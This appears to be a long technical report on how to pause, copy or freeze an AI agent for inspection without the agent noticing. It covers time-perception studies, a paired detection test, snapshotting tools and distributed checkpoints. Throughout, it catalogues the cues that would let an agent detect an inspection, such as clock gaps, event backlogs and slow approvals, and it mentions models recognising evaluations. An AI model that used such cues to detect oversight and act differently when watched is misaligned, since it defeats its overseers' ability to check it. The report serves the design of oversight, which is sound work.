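In the dialogue experiment by Wang and colleagues, six models compared two responses to the same prompt and judged which had taken longer to generate. They were told that both had been generated at the same constant speed. From the text alone, they were right 67 to 92 per cent of the time, mostly by comparing length. When the researchers added timestamps showing that the longer response had taken less time, accuracy fell to 27 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B but was 99 per cent for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Weaker models may thus be more likely than stronger ones to judge by length even when timestamps contradict it. These models were judging other conversations, though, not their own waiting time.

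Models do worse when they estimate their own running time without a clock. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested GPT-5, GPT-4o and two smaller open models on 68 tasks. Before starting, GPT-5 typically overestimated its time by a factor of 6 and GPT-4o by a factor of 3.6. After finishing, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds. On six longer jobs with tools, such as debugging a project, estimates made beforehand were wrong by factors of 5 to 10. Estimates made afterward were worse. GPT-4o reported 30 seconds for jobs that had run for 10 minutes.

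Newer agents do much better when their history contains time cues. In October 2026, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. In one experiment with 222 tasks, each agent had to work on a task for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of runs, Sol in 39 per cent and Fable in 4 per cent. But when a task had no set time, Astra's predictions of how long it would take were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9.

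Another part of AgentTime is closer to what a paused agent would have to do. It took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked each agent how long its run had taken. With the session's history available, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and other explicit time cues, Sol's error rose to a factor of 5.38, and Fable and Astra were each off by a factor of about 2.6. Short science questions caused most of Sol's and Astra's error. With those questions excluded, the factors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

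These factors give a rough idea of whether an agent could detect a pause by comparing the length of a session with the amount of work it did. Suppose A works for an hour and someone pauses it for 40 minutes during that work. The session lasts 100 minutes, which is 1.67 times the 60 minutes A's steps took. An agent that estimates the session's length to within a factor of 1.07 could easily detect the difference, but one that is typically off by a factor of 2 could not. This assumes that the agent makes the comparison, and that its estimates would be as accurate for a paused session, which AgentTime did not test.

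Every transcript that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined also contained time cues, such as a test tool's report that it had finished in 2.34 seconds or the dates in a file listing. Many agents searched their own transcripts for clock readings. An inspector who removes dates from messages but not from file listings may therefore hide very little.

An agent may also estimate time from how much it has done. In a preliminary study of 200 Claude Code runs, the number of visible events in a run had a correlation of 0.91 with the run's duration, slightly higher than the 0.86 for the agents' own estimates. In Codex, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.48. An event count would reflect a pause only through messages from the paused agent's colleagues.

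An agent could also miss a pause that happens before it first checks a clock. On one question with a 75-second limit, Fable thought for ten minutes before its first clock check and then paced itself from that reading.

### Evidence that is present and evidence that is used

The studies measure tool choices, duration estimates and pacing, but none shows how an agent would interpret a jump in its colleagues' work. Most also tested models that newer ones have since replaced. AgentTime is the exception among the duration studies, and it found large differences even between three current agents, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

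Research on interrupted models doesn't settle the question either. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) describes a procedure that stops a model partway through its reasoning, inserts extra tokens to mark the interruption, and has the model continue from the partial text. The model therefore doesn't have to detect the interruption itself, whereas an inspector who wants to hide a pause would leave those tokens out.

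An agent's local history can contain evidence of a pause without affecting what the agent does. The models in TicToc were given timestamps but rarely mentioned them. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, some models used the date in their reasoning but not in their advice. A test therefore has to measure separately what the history reveals, what the agent remarks on and what it does.

The history may also include more than text. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) fed the number of elapsed seconds directly into the internal layers of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The model had to make choices that depended on the time, such as whether to refresh stored data that might have expired. After training, it chose correctly in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent when the researchers withheld the elapsed time. Accuracy fell to 33 per cent when they shuffled the times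 between examples, because the model followed the wrong values. Similar training with timestamps in the text produced 99 per cent accuracy.

Siavoshian and colleagues state explicitly that the model did not keep time by itself. But their method shows that an agent could receive the time in a form that no transcript records, so an inspector who reads only the transcript would conclude that the agent had no clock.

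### A paired test

A direct test compares two runs of the same team that start from the same files, messages and tasks. A coin toss decides which run includes a pause. The runs will differ even without the pause, because model output varies and people do different things on different days. But if the tester repeats this over many tasks, consistent differences between the paused and unpaused runs should come from the pause.

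The test should match the conditions of the real inspection. If the two people in the team wouldn't normally know that someone had stopped A, they shouldn't know during the test either, because they might mention it. If the inspector plans to remove timestamps, the tester should remove them from both runs, because timestamps missing from only one run will distinguish it from the other.

A third run in each set can help distinguish noticing a gap from suspecting an inspection. In this run, one of A's tool calls takes 40 minutes while its colleagues keep working. A returns to much the same backlog as after the pause, but has an ordinary explanation for it. If A becomes more guarded only after the pause, the lack of an explanation is probably the cause.

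The tester then gives an independent judge A's local history from one run and asks whether it contains a pause. The judge can be a person or a model, and should see everything A received and nothing else. The tester should check the exported files for dates that A never saw, and should cut both histories after the same number of A's steps, because their length can also reveal the pause. If both runs last three hours, A takes 90 steps in the ordinary run but only 70 in the paused one. The cut should be late enough to include delayed cues, such as a colleague's remark hours after the pause.

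A weak judge can make a pause look hidden when it isn't. To check for this, the tester can include some 40-minute pauses that nobody has tried to hide. In the running example, a rule that reports a pause whenever six or more events arrive between two steps is right more than 99 per cent of the time on these. A judge that is right only 60 per cent of the time on them isn't good enough to certify that a harder-to-detect pause is hidden. The judge should also be at least as capable as A and know the team's usual pace.

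The judge can see one history at a time or both histories from a pair, but scores from the two methods aren't comparable. For a 2-minute pause in the running example, the best rule based on event counts is right 64 per cent of the time with single histories. If the judge sees both, picks the one with more events and guesses when they are equal, it is right about 69 per cent of the time. Single histories are closer to A's situation, because A never sees the run in which nobody paused it.

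Even then, the judge has an advantage, because it starts from a known 50 per cent chance that a history contains a pause. Suppose it correctly identifies 90 per cent of paused histories and 90 per cent of the others. If only one in fifty of A's stretches of work contains a pause, A should be only about 16 per cent confident that a stretch identified as paused on the same evidence does contain one.

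### What the agent says and does

While the judge examines the histories, the tester can look for unprompted signs that A noticed the pause, such as remarks in its messages or reasoning about missing time, sudden progress or having been offline. Whoever marks the remarks shouldn't know which runs contained a pause. The unpaused runs are essential for comparison, because an agent may well comment on how much its colleagues have done after an ordinary busy spell. If A makes such remarks in 9 of 60 paused runs and 3 of 60 unpaused ones, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.4 points, so it could still be due to chance.

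Changes in behaviour need the same comparison. After a pause, A might check the time, read a shared log, ask a colleague what happened or become more careful about its permissions. It will probably also read more messages, but only because more are waiting. The run with the slow tool call is a better comparison here than the ordinary run because it leaves A with a similar amount to read. The tester should choose which behaviours to measure in advance. With twenty behaviours and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each, an average of one will appear to change by chance.

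Reasoning traces are useful but incomplete. In TicToc, the smallest Qwen3 models sometimes decided in their reasoning to answer directly and then called a tool anyway. This happened in 25 per cent of cases for the 1.7-billion-parameter model but under 2 per cent for models with 8 billion or more. A model may also omit from its reasoning something that influenced its action, so the tester should look for changes in behaviour even when there is no mention of a gap in the traces.

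| Judge | Agent | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies paused runs | Reacts to pauses | The history reveals the pause and the agent uses the evidence |
| Identifies paused runs | Shows no reaction | The evidence is there, but the agent doesn't use it or doesn't show that it does |
| Does no better than chance | Reacts to pauses | The judge is too weak, or the agent receives something the judge doesn't |
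| Does no better than chance | Shows no reaction | The test found no sign of detection, though it may have been too small to find one |

If the judge identifies paused runs but A shows no reaction, the pause is unnoticed but not hidden. That may be enough for one inspection of one model, but it offers little protection if a developer replaces the model with a better one or if A rereads its history with a reason to look for pauses.

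### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the judge sees 100 histories, half of them with a pause. A judge that guessed would get 50 right on average, with a standard error of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A score of 60 is two standard errors above chance, and a guessing judge would score 60 or more about 2.8 per cent of the time. Such a score would be reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the histories reveal something.

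A score of 50 out of 100 is even weaker evidence that the pause is hidden. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 60 per cent, so the judge's true accuracy could be 60 per cent. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points on either side takes about 385 histories.

The table gives the number of histories needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a judge's ability, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the judge is only guessing.

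| Judge's true accuracy | Histories needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 620 |
| 60% | About 150 |
| 64% (a 2-minute pause, judged by event count) | About 80 |
| 70% | About 40 |

Unprompted remarks need a different calculation, because the tester usually hopes to see none. If A notices a pause with probability p and always shows it, the chance of no detections in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. For 60 runs, this falls to 5 per cent when p is 4.9 per cent. So even if A shows no sign of noticing in 60 runs, the true rate could still be about 5 per cent. The upper limit on p is about 3/n, so lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a detection.

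At a detection rate of 5 per cent per pause, the chance that A notices at least one of twenty pauses is 64 per cent. At 1 per cent, it is 18 per cent. Once A has noticed one pause, it may start watching for others, which would make later detections more likely than this calculation assumes.

These numbers assume that the runs are independent. If 60 runs consist of six attempts at each of ten tasks, and A behaves the same way in every attempt at a given task, the tester has only ten independent observations. With no detections in ten observations, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. Using many different tasks is therefore better than repeating a few.

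To save time, the tester can have A's colleagues do their 40 minutes of work once, then resume A many times from the saved result. But all those runs share one backlog, so they mostly show how A's responses to the same evidence vary. The tester still needs many different backlogs to find out how often a pause goes unnoticed.

### Why asking the agent contaminates the test

Asking A whether someone had paused it would be much simpler, but would add the question to A's local history. If the tester asked only after pauses, A could infer the pause from the question alone. Asking in both runs solves that problem, but still gives A an idea it might not have had and a reason to look for evidence. The answer then shows what A can work out when prompted, which may be much more than it had noticed.

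Just asking an agent to keep track of time can change its behaviour considerably. When Sehgal and colleagues told agents to calculate the elapsed and remaining time before each action, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 35.7 per cent of negotiations, up from 1.7 per cent. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse. In a version of the 4-minute negotiation without the simulated delay for message length, the same instruction cut GPT-5-mini's success rate from 98 to 21 per cent. Since the effect can be large in either direction, a tester can't simply subtract it from the results.

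The agent's answer may also be wrong. GPT-4o's report of 30 seconds for a 10-minute job suggests that a model will give a confident answer about its own past with little basis. An agent might say that someone paused it because the question implies it. Models can also sometimes recognise an evaluation, and a question about pauses would make this one easier to recognise.

If the tester still wants an answer, the safest approach is to finish the run, save everything that will be scored and then question a copy of A. In AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko questioned copies of finished sessions. The tester should put the same question to copies from the paused and unpaused runs. If 70 per cent of the paused copies and 60 per cent of the unpaused ones say yes, only the 10-point difference is evidence of detection. The copies must not write to the team's shared notes, or A and its colleagues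 could read about the test later.

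## Inspecting a copy while the original keeps working

An inspector can question a copy of A without waiting for the run to end. With suitable tools, the inspector copies A's state in about a second, lets A continue, and spends the next 40 minutes examining the copy and A's records. A's colleagues have no time to get ahead of it, so there is very little to hide.

### What an agent's state consists of

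An agent's state is everything that determines how it will respond to whatever it receives next. In a language-model agent, it has six parts.

| Part | What it contains | How to copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, fixed in training, with which the model turns input into output | Use the same ones, since A's work doesn't change them |
| Context | The text that the model reads at each step | Save the text |
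| Stored memory | Notes that A keeps outside its context and can look up | Copy the files or database |
| Working files | Documents, code and installed software, along with any programs A has running | Take a snapshot of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which A works |
| Open tool calls | Requests that A has sent and that nobody has answered yet | Wait for the answers, or pass them on to the copy as well |
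| Sampling state | The settings and random numbers that decide which token comes next | Save them, if the system gives access to them |

The weights are usually the largest part of a copy, but the original and the copy can share them. NVIDIA's *Restore LLM Inference Capacity in Seconds with Shadow Engine Recovery* describes a backup for the program that runs a model. The backup sits idle on the same GPUs (the processors that do the model's calculations) and uses the weights already in their memory. NVIDIA built it to recover from crashes, but an inspector could similarly run a copy of an agent beside the original. The GPUs also hold intermediate results for the text so far, but the model can recompute these from the context.

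Open tool calls are harder, because their effects lie outside anything the inspector can copy. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that mailboxes, payment systems and remote databases stay as they are when someone restores an agent to an earlier state. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that transferred money through a simulated bank, which used reference numbers to recognise repeated requests. In all 10 trials, when the agent resumed from a checkpoint (a saved state) made before the transfer, it paid again under a new number and the bank accepted the payment. A copy with working access to A's tools could also repeat a payment while A carried on.

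The copy starts where A was, but the two may soon diverge despite the saved sampling state. Zheng and colleagues note that even with random choice switched off, small rounding differences in GPU calculations can lead to different text.

### Copying at a step boundary

The best moment to copy A is between two steps, when the model is computing nothing and no tool is halfway through changing a file. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, describe a sandbox that makes such copies in milliseconds. They built it for agents that try several solutions to a problem and return to earlier ones, but the procedure would suit an inspector too:

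1. DeltaBox waits until the agent has finished its current action.
2. It makes the existing files read-only and adds an empty layer on top, which will hold all later changes.
3. It creates a second process with the same memory as the agent's and keeps it frozen.
4. The original continues. A separate program holds its connection to the model, so a request already on its way isn't lost.

Under copy-on-write, the two processes share the same memory until one of them changes part of it, and the operating system then copies only that part. This saves a lot of work. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues measured, an average step changed 12.2 per cent of the process's memory and about 0.005 per cent of its files. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) also applies copy-on-write to an agent's files, and the time needed to create a branch doesn't grow with the number of files.

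A copy's files and conversation have to come from the same moment. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that removes malware from a project, scans the result and records that the project is clean. If someone then restores the old files but keeps the newer conversation, the agent believes that the infected files have passed the scan. An inspector who made a copy like this might conclude that A had lied about the scan.

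### How long the original stops

Sandboxes often run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers. A checkpoint of a virtual machine usually records the state of its processor, devices and memory. The simplest method stops the machine until the copying is finished. Live checkpointing lets the machine run during most of the copying, either by using copy-on-write or by going back at the end to copy whatever has changed.

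These ideas are much older than language-model agents. Sun and Blough used copy-on-write to shorten the pauses in *Fast, Lightweight Virtual Machine Checkpointing*. Lu, Ravindran and Kim (2012) cut the downtime of single machines by up to 45 per cent compared with earlier systems in *VPC*.

GPUs make live checkpointing harder because they lack the hardware that ordinary processors use to track changes to memory. *PhoenixOS* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) solves this in software. It intercepts the commands a program sends to the GPU, predicts which parts of memory each command will change, and checks the prediction as the command runs. An inspector needs such a system only if the copy must include the GPU's memory, for instance to capture a model partway through generating a sentence.

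The last column of the table uses the running example's rate of 24 events an hour.

| What someone copies or moves | Method | Stop | Extra events A can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| An E2B sandbox | Stops the virtual machine | 1.07 s | 0.007 |
| A CubeSandbox sandbox | Snapshot of the virtual machine | 0.84 s | 0.006 |
| A DeltaBox sandbox | Copy-on-write while the agent waits for the model | None (10.83 ms of work) | 0 |
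| Training of a 13-billion-parameter model | Stops the GPUs | 3.2 s | 0.02 |
| The same training | PhoenixOS, copy-on-write | 0.185 s | 0.001 |
| A running 70-billion-parameter model, moved to another machine | Stops the GPUs | 12.35 s | 0.08 |
| The same move | PhoenixOS, copying changes again at the end | 3.7 s | 0.02 |

Dong and colleagues measured the sandboxes, and Wei and colleagues measured the GPU workloads. More recently, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Checkpoint/Restore Made Fast and Lightweight*, reported checkpoints that take 63.6 per cent less time than PhoenixOS's.

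A 1-second stop adds about 0.007 events to the 0.8 that A expects between two steps. If A guessed from the event count whether it had been stopped, it would be right about 50.15 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a 2-minute pause. Even copying A at every step would stop it for only 30 seconds an hour, or 0.2 events out of 24, far less than the ordinary variation from hour to hour.

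Larger sandboxes can stop for longer. Dong and colleagues cite a figure from E2B of about 4 seconds per gibibyte of memory, so an 8-gibibyte machine might stop for about 32 seconds. A's chance of finding three or more events at its next step would then rise from 4.7 to about 8 per cent, so finding that many would still be weak evidence of a pause.

Precise clocks are a bigger risk here than colleagues' progress. If a program in the sandbox logs the time ten times a second, a 1-second pause leaves an obvious gap. Copying can also slow the original down. Lu et al. measured a performance loss of up to 16 per cent. If all of A's steps took 16 per cent longer, A would see about 0.93 events per step instead of 0.8, which it could notice over several hours but not from one step to the next.

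### Which agent systems can save and branch a session

Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems that save and restore agents and described five in detail. The systems differ a lot in what they save, and not all let an inspector start a copy without disturbing the original.

| System | What it saves | When | How it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation, intermediate results and pending work | After every round of the workflow | Continues or branches from any saved point |
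| CrewAI | Task progress, results and the agents' memory | By default, after each task | Resumes from a chosen checkpoint |
| Hermes | Project files | Before the agent changes files | Restores the files and removes the latest turn of the conversation |
| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | Restores the files, the history or both |
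| E2B | The whole sandbox, including running programs | When the developer requests it | Starts one or more new sandboxes |

E2B comes closest to what an inspector needs, because the original sandbox continues after the snapshot and the copy runs in a new one. LangGraph can branch the conversation but doesn't save the working files, so the inspector also needs a snapshot of the sandbox from the same moment. Dong and colleagues have written adapters that connect DeltaBox to LangGraph, Codex and the coding agent SWE-agent. Hermes and Cline save checkpoints mainly to let users undo mistakes. Restoring one in A's own workspace would rewind A, so an inspector would first have to move the saved files elsewhere.

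Many agents have no such feature. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run for long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back an agent's state.

### What a copy can answer

The inspector can answer some questions without running the copy. Its context, stored notes and files can show what instructions A has received and what A has recorded about its colleagues and unfinished tasks.

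The inspector runs the saved context through the same weights and records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading and writing. This requires access to the weights, which a customer of a commercial model normally doesn't have. The recomputed activations may differ slightly from the original ones because of rounding.

The inspector can also ask the copy questions, such as why it changed a file or what it would do if a colleague asked for a password. The inspector can put each question to a fresh copy so that earlier questions don't influence later answers. DeltaBox can start up to 64 copies from one saved state, at about 0.5 to 5 milliseconds each.

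Several copies are useful even for a single question, because the model might answer it differently each time. If A would agree to a harmful request 10 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing it agree at least once is 10 per cent with one copy and 90 per cent with 22. If A would agree only 1 per cent of the time, it is slightly more likely than not that none of 64 copies would agree.

The inspector can't learn from any of this what A will do with its live colleagues, because that depends on messages they haven't written yet and on choices that A and the copy may make differently. A copy asked directly about a password may also respond differently than A would if B made the same request in the middle of a job.

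### Running the copy onward

To see how A would go on working, the inspector has to let the copy take further steps, and the copy then needs colleagues of its own. Without them, it receives no messages, edits or commits. In the running example, the chance that an agent with active colleagues sees no events is 45 per cent for one step, 1.8 per cent for five steps in a row and about 1 in 3,000 for ten. The copy would soon have good evidence that something had happened to its team or to itself.

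The inspector could replay to the copy whatever the original receives. This works only while the two behave alike. If A asks B about a test and the copy doesn't, the copy will still receive B's answer.

Another option is to copy B, C and D as well, much as Burtsev, Radhakrishnan and colleagues did with entire test networks in *Transparent Checkpoints of Closed Distributed Systems in Emulab*. But the inspector cannot copy the two people, who together normally produce 6 events an hour. The copied agents would see no events from either person, and normally only 5 per cent of half-hour periods pass without one. A model could write messages in the people's place, but the inspector would then have to test whether the copied agents could tell the difference.

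The copy must also be unable to affect anything in A's observable set. It holds A's passwords and permissions, including any single-use approval that A hasn't used yet. In both of Zheng and colleagues' trials with a server that kept no record of used approvals, a restored agent could use one a second time. If the server does keep a record and the copy uses the approval first, A's attempt will fail, which gives A a cue that a backlog would not. A could also get a cue if the copy posts in the team's chat or uses up A's allowance with the model provider.

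A safer arrangement gives the copy simulated tools, or recorded answers from the real ones. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a system called Crab supplies saved responses so that a restored agent doesn't repeat actions it has already completed. Zheng and colleagues propose a filter that returns the recorded answer when a new request means the same as an old one, and blocks requests that differ. They tested the attacks but haven't yet built the filter. Neither method can supply a real answer to a request that A never made, so the inspector has to invent more answers the longer the copy runs.

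### The original keeps acting

The main drawback of inspecting a copy is that A keeps working. During a 40-minute inspection, A takes about 20 steps, any of which could delete data, send a message outside the team or pass a bad instruction to B. If A had a 2 per cent chance of doing serious harm at each step, it would have a 33 per cent chance of doing so before the inspection ended. A real pause would prevent A from doing any harm during those 40 minutes.

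The inspector can reduce this risk by first looking for evidence that would justify stopping A immediately, and by having several people or programs examine separate copies at the same time. If the team already requires a person to approve risky actions, that person can also hold A's requests until the inspection is over. An unusually slow approval could suggest to A that it is being inspected, but A may have seen many slow approvals before.

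Findings about the copy also go out of date. Suppose the inspector discovers that A has misunderstood which files it may change. A may have corrected the mistake since the copy was made, or it may have acted on it several times. The inspector has to check the 20 steps A took in the meantime before responding.

If A still needs correcting, the simplest way is to have a person send it a new instruction, which needs no pause. Changing A's stored notes between two steps is also quick, but A may notice the difference if it remembers the old text. Replacing the model or removing some of A's tools may require a stop that everyone can see.

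Replacing A with the corrected copy would be a poor way to hide the inspection. The copy would find the usual backlog of 16 events, plus 20 steps of work under its own name that it has no record of doing. Colleagues might thank it for an answer it never gave. This would be much harder to explain than an ordinary 40-minute gap.

### Whether copying avoids the question

Copying an agent answers the original question, whether an agent can be stopped and resumed without noticing, only for stops of about a second. Examining the copy for 40 minutes does not show how to hide a 40-minute pause, because the original keeps working during the inspection.

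That objection matters less than it may seem, because most inspectors would stop A only to find out what is in its state. If they can learn the same thing from a copy, they don't need to solve the harder problem of hiding a long pause. The objection is much stronger when the inspector needs A itself to stop, perhaps because A may be causing harm or because its state includes something that can't be copied, such as a live session with an outside service. A copy can't replace a pause in those cases, and hiding the pause means dealing with everything A's colleagues do in the meantime.

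## Pausing everything the agent can observe

If the inspector also pauses Agent A's colleagues, they can't get ahead of it. The most complete version stops everything in A's observable set and resumes all of it from the same state 40 minutes later. Nobody sends a message or edits a file in the meantime, so A finds no backlog.

Pausing everything the agent can observe works for a closed group, which is a set of agents and services that receives nothing from outside. Computer scientists have paused closed groups of machines while leaving very little sign of the pause inside. Most of the difficulty arises because a team that includes people and uses the internet isn't closed.

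### Recording states that fit together

Even saving the state of several computers is awkward, because without a shared clock they can't all record their states at the same instant. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, show the problem with two processes, p and q, that pass a single token back and forth. Suppose p records its state while it holds the token, then sends the token to q. If the channel between them is recorded while the token is in transit, the combined record contains two tokens. If the channel is instead recorded first, while it is empty, and p is recorded after it sends the token, the record contains none.

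Their algorithm avoids both errors with a marker, a special message that doesn't affect the work. After a process records its state, it sends a marker on every outgoing channel before sending anything else on that channel. If a process receives a marker before it has recorded its state, it records its state immediately and records the channel that brought the marker as empty. If it has already recorded its state, it lists as in transit every message that arrived on that channel after it recorded its state and before the marker arrived.

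Lecture slides from Princeton University (2019) work through an example in which processes P and Q hold six coloured tokens:

1. P holds a green and a yellow token. It records both, sends a marker to Q and then sends the yellow token.
2. Meanwhile, Q sends an orange token to P.
3. Q receives the marker. It records the three tokens it still holds, records the channel from P as empty, and sends a marker to P.
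4. P receives the orange token and then Q's marker. P has already recorded its state, so it lists the orange token as in transit from Q.

Each of the six tokens appears in the record exactly once. The yellow token reaches Q after the marker, so Q doesn't count it a second time. Channels must deliver messages in the order sent, or the yellow token could overtake the marker.

The result is a consistent cut, meaning that every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. The system may never have been in that state, but Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have reached it from the state in which the recording began, and could then have reached the state in which the recording ended. That is enough for an inspector who only wants a usable copy of the whole team.

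### Why a consistent cut does not hide a stop

The algorithm records the system's state without stopping any process. Chandy and Lamport compare it to photographers who piece together a picture of a sky full of migrating birds and can't make the birds keep still. An inspector who wants a pause has to stop the processes separately, and the cut can be consistent even if they stop at very different times.

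Suppose each agent stops as soon as it has recorded its state. A goes first, but B, C and D check their messages only occasionally, so they keep working for another five minutes before they notice the markers. In that time they produce 1.5 events on average, whereas A normally sees 0.6 events from them between two steps. If everyone later resumes together, A receives all the events from those five minutes at once. The record correctly lists these events as in transit, so the cut is consistent, but their arrival together still gives A a cue that it was paused.

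Clocks are a bigger problem, because any agent that can read the time will find 40 minutes missing even if the whole team stops at exactly the same instant. A hidden stop therefore has to be almost simultaneous, stop the clocks, and deliver messages in transit with the delays they would have had without the stop. Burtsev and colleagues attempted all of this in 2009.

### How Emulab stopped a network and its clocks

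Emulab is a public testbed, run by the University of Utah, that lends researchers real computers connected by real network links for testing network software. Most experiments are closed to outside systems, apart from a few known services such as file storage. Researchers could choose how an experiment started, but they couldn't suspend it and continue later. If the machines were needed for someone else, everything in their memory and on their disks was lost.

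Burtsev and colleagues wanted checkpoints that the software under test could not detect. They call a checkpoint transparent if, from inside the system, a run with it looks the same as a run without it. Elapsed time, processor time, disk speed, network delays and bandwidth should all stay the same. This is stricter than the usual meaning of "transparent", which only requires that the software can be saved without modification. It is also stricter than requiring only an equally likely history.

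The method relies on the principle that a checkpoint does not affect an experiment if it instantly freezes both the experiment's execution and its time. Neither is simple to freeze in practice.

Emulab's experiments ran in virtual machines, which share some of their state with the software that hosts them for speed. A virtual machine's own operating system therefore has to help save it, so some code must keep running while the rest stops. Burtsev and colleagues separated the two with a temporal firewall, a thin layer of control in the core of the operating system. All user programs and most of the operating system stop inside the firewall, while six operating system threads and a few device drivers outside it run long enough to save the machine.

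Time also has to stop inside the firewall. The host normally supplies each virtual machine with the date, the time since it started, and regular timer signals. The machine refines these by reading a processor counter that goes up with every cycle. During a checkpoint, the host stops updating the times and sending the signals, and the machine can't read the counter. The host also stops recording how long the machine has been running, waiting or idle, since the operating system uses those figures to share out processor time. Afterward, all the clocks continue from where they stopped.

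Several machines also have to stop together. If a sender stops before a receiver, an unexplained delay appears at the receiver. If the receiver stops first, packets (the small pieces in which a network carries data) arrive while it can't accept them. The system then has to store them and replay them later. Replaying them slowly delays the packets behind them, while replaying them quickly creates a burst that may overflow the receiver's memory.

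Emulab can address this by sending "checkpoint at time t" in advance and letting each machine stop by its own clock, because a "checkpoint now" message would reach different machines at different times. It synchronises those clocks over a separate control network, with an error of about 200 microseconds under ideal conditions. When every machine has finished saving, Emulab sends a second message to resume them all.

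The checkpoint must also preserve packets already in transit. Emulab imitates slow or long-distance links by placing a computer, called a delay node, in the middle of a link to hold each packet for the right length of time, so most packets in transit are waiting in a delay node. Burtsev and colleagues freeze the delay nodes along with everything else and save their queues, so a packet with 30 milliseconds left to wait still has 30 milliseconds left after the checkpoint. Only the few packets on the wire need to be stored at the receiving end.

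### What the machines could still detect

To test this, Burtsev and colleagues ran small programs that measured time, processor speed and network traffic, and took a checkpoint every 5 seconds.

| What the program measured | Normally | Around a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A loop that takes 20 milliseconds | Within 28 microseconds in 97% of rounds | Within about 80 microseconds |
| A calculation that takes 236.6 milliseconds | Within 9 milliseconds in 90% of rounds | Within 27 milliseconds |
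| Gap between packets on a fast link | 18 microseconds on average | 5,801, 816, 399 and 330 microseconds at the first four checkpoints |

The calculation was less accurate because the host was still busy with the checkpoint. This is barely noticeable, since even listing a folder's contents on the host slowed the calculation by 5 to 7 milliseconds. The network gaps were too short to make the connection resend data. When four machines shared a 3-gigabyte file over BitTorrent, each checkpoint caused a small dip in speed but no lasting change.

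Moving an experiment off its machines and back left a much larger trace. To shorten the wait, Emulab resumed the experiment while its disk contents were still arriving in the background. This cut the speed of a disk-heavy job by 45 per cent and made it take 19 per cent longer. A program that monitored its disk speed could have noticed the slowdown.

The network gaps are harder to remove. Suppose the sender's clock is 300 microseconds ahead of the receiver's, and both machines stop when their own clocks show noon. The sender stops 300 microseconds before the receiver, whose clock is still running and correctly measures 300 microseconds in which nothing arrives. Freezing the receiver's clock at noon can't remove that gap. Burtsev and colleagues therefore describe the accuracy of clock synchronisation as a fundamental limit on how well they can hide a checkpoint.

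This limit hardly matters for a team of language-model agents. It depends on how far apart in time the machines stop and resume, so it shouldn't grow with the length of the pause. Even a one-second mismatch would be no easier for A to notice than the one-second stop needed to copy A. A program in A's sandbox that timed individual packets might detect the stop, but A couldn't detect it from its colleagues' progress. Emulab's other limit, contact with the outside, is much more serious for such a team.

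### Services that keep running outside

After a checkpoint, an experiment's clocks are behind everyone else's, so a file it reads from an outside server may have a date later than the experiment's current time. Burtsev and colleagues handle this with a filter that converts the times in incoming messages to the experiment's time and those in outgoing messages back to real time. They built the filter for the file server, where they knew exactly which parts of a message contain times.

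Services that keep track of an ongoing exchange are harder to handle. Emulab's event scheduler, which starts programs at set times, keeps open connections to the machines in the experiment, and these can break while only one end is frozen. Burtsev and colleagues proposed moving the scheduler into the closed group but had not yet done so. They state that no general solution can cover every kind of interaction with the outside world.

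A filter for A's team could correct the date on a message from one of the two people, but the message is in ordinary language and might also read "I've been waiting since two" or "good morning". Someone would have to rewrite the text, and keep doing so after the inspection, because the agents' clocks would stay 40 minutes behind. After twelve such inspections the clocks would be eight hours behind, and the people would be starting work in the middle of the agents' night. The inspector could slowly bring the clocks back into line, but they would then run visibly fast compared with the agents' own steps.

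### Freezing the running example

In the example team, the inspector can stop A, B, C and D but not the two people. If B, C and D stop for 40 minutes, the team loses 3 × 40 = 120 agent-minutes of work, on top of the 40 minutes that A loses anyway.

The next table shows how much that helps, assuming that B, C and D each produce 6 of the 24 events an hour. The last column uses the stricter test from earlier, in which A raises an alarm if it finds six or more events at one step.

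| Stopped for 40 minutes | Colleagues' work lost | Events at A's next step | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | None | 16.8 | 99.9% |
| A and B | 40 agent-minutes | 12.8 | 99% |
| A, B and C | 80 agent-minutes | 8.8 | 87% |
| All four agents | 120 agent-minutes | 4.8 | 35% |
| All four agents, with both people away | 120 agent-minutes | 0.8 | 0.02% |

A partial freeze brings little benefit for the burden it places on the inspector. Each additional agent adds the same burden, but the first makes almost no difference, and most of the benefit comes only when nothing is left running. With all four agents stopped, A sees about as many events as after an unhidden 10-minute pause.

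Counting all the events together also overstates how well the freeze hides the pause, because A can usually see who sent each one. The two people produce about 4 events during the pause, where A would expect 0.2 between two steps. Without a pause, four or more would occur only about 6 times in 100,000. If A raises an alarm at four or more events from people, it detects 60 per cent of these pauses instead of 35 per cent, with fewer false alarms.

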